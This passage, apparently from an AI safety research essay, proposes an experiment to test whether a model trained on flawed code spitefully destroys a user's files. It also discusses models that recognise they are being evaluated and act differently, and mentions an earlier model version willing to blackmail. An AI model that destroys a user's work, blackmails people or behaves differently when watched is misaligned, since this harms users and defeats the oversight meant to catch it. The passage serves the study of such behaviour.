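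An experiment on a model trained on flawed code would test several of the conditions together. Researchers could put the model in charge of storage, guarantee it the space it needs, and let it give up some of that space to destroy either Ana's irreplaceable work or an equally large folder that nobody wants. A model with a general tendency to delete things would give up space to destroy either one, while a model with the goal of hurting Ana would do so only to destroy her work. The researchers could then reword the instructions, block the first method, and repeat the choice in new conversations that don't ask the model to play a villain.

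What the model gives up has to matter to it, however. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that the preferences of many recent models did not motivate them, so losing points or storage may not matter to such a model. Before measuring spite, researchers would need to find something the model will reliably work to keep.

Researchers would also have to prevent the model from recognising the test. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to blackmail anyone. A model that recognises the test might spare Ana but treat her differently in real use. It might also ruin her in the test while believing that neither she nor her files exist.
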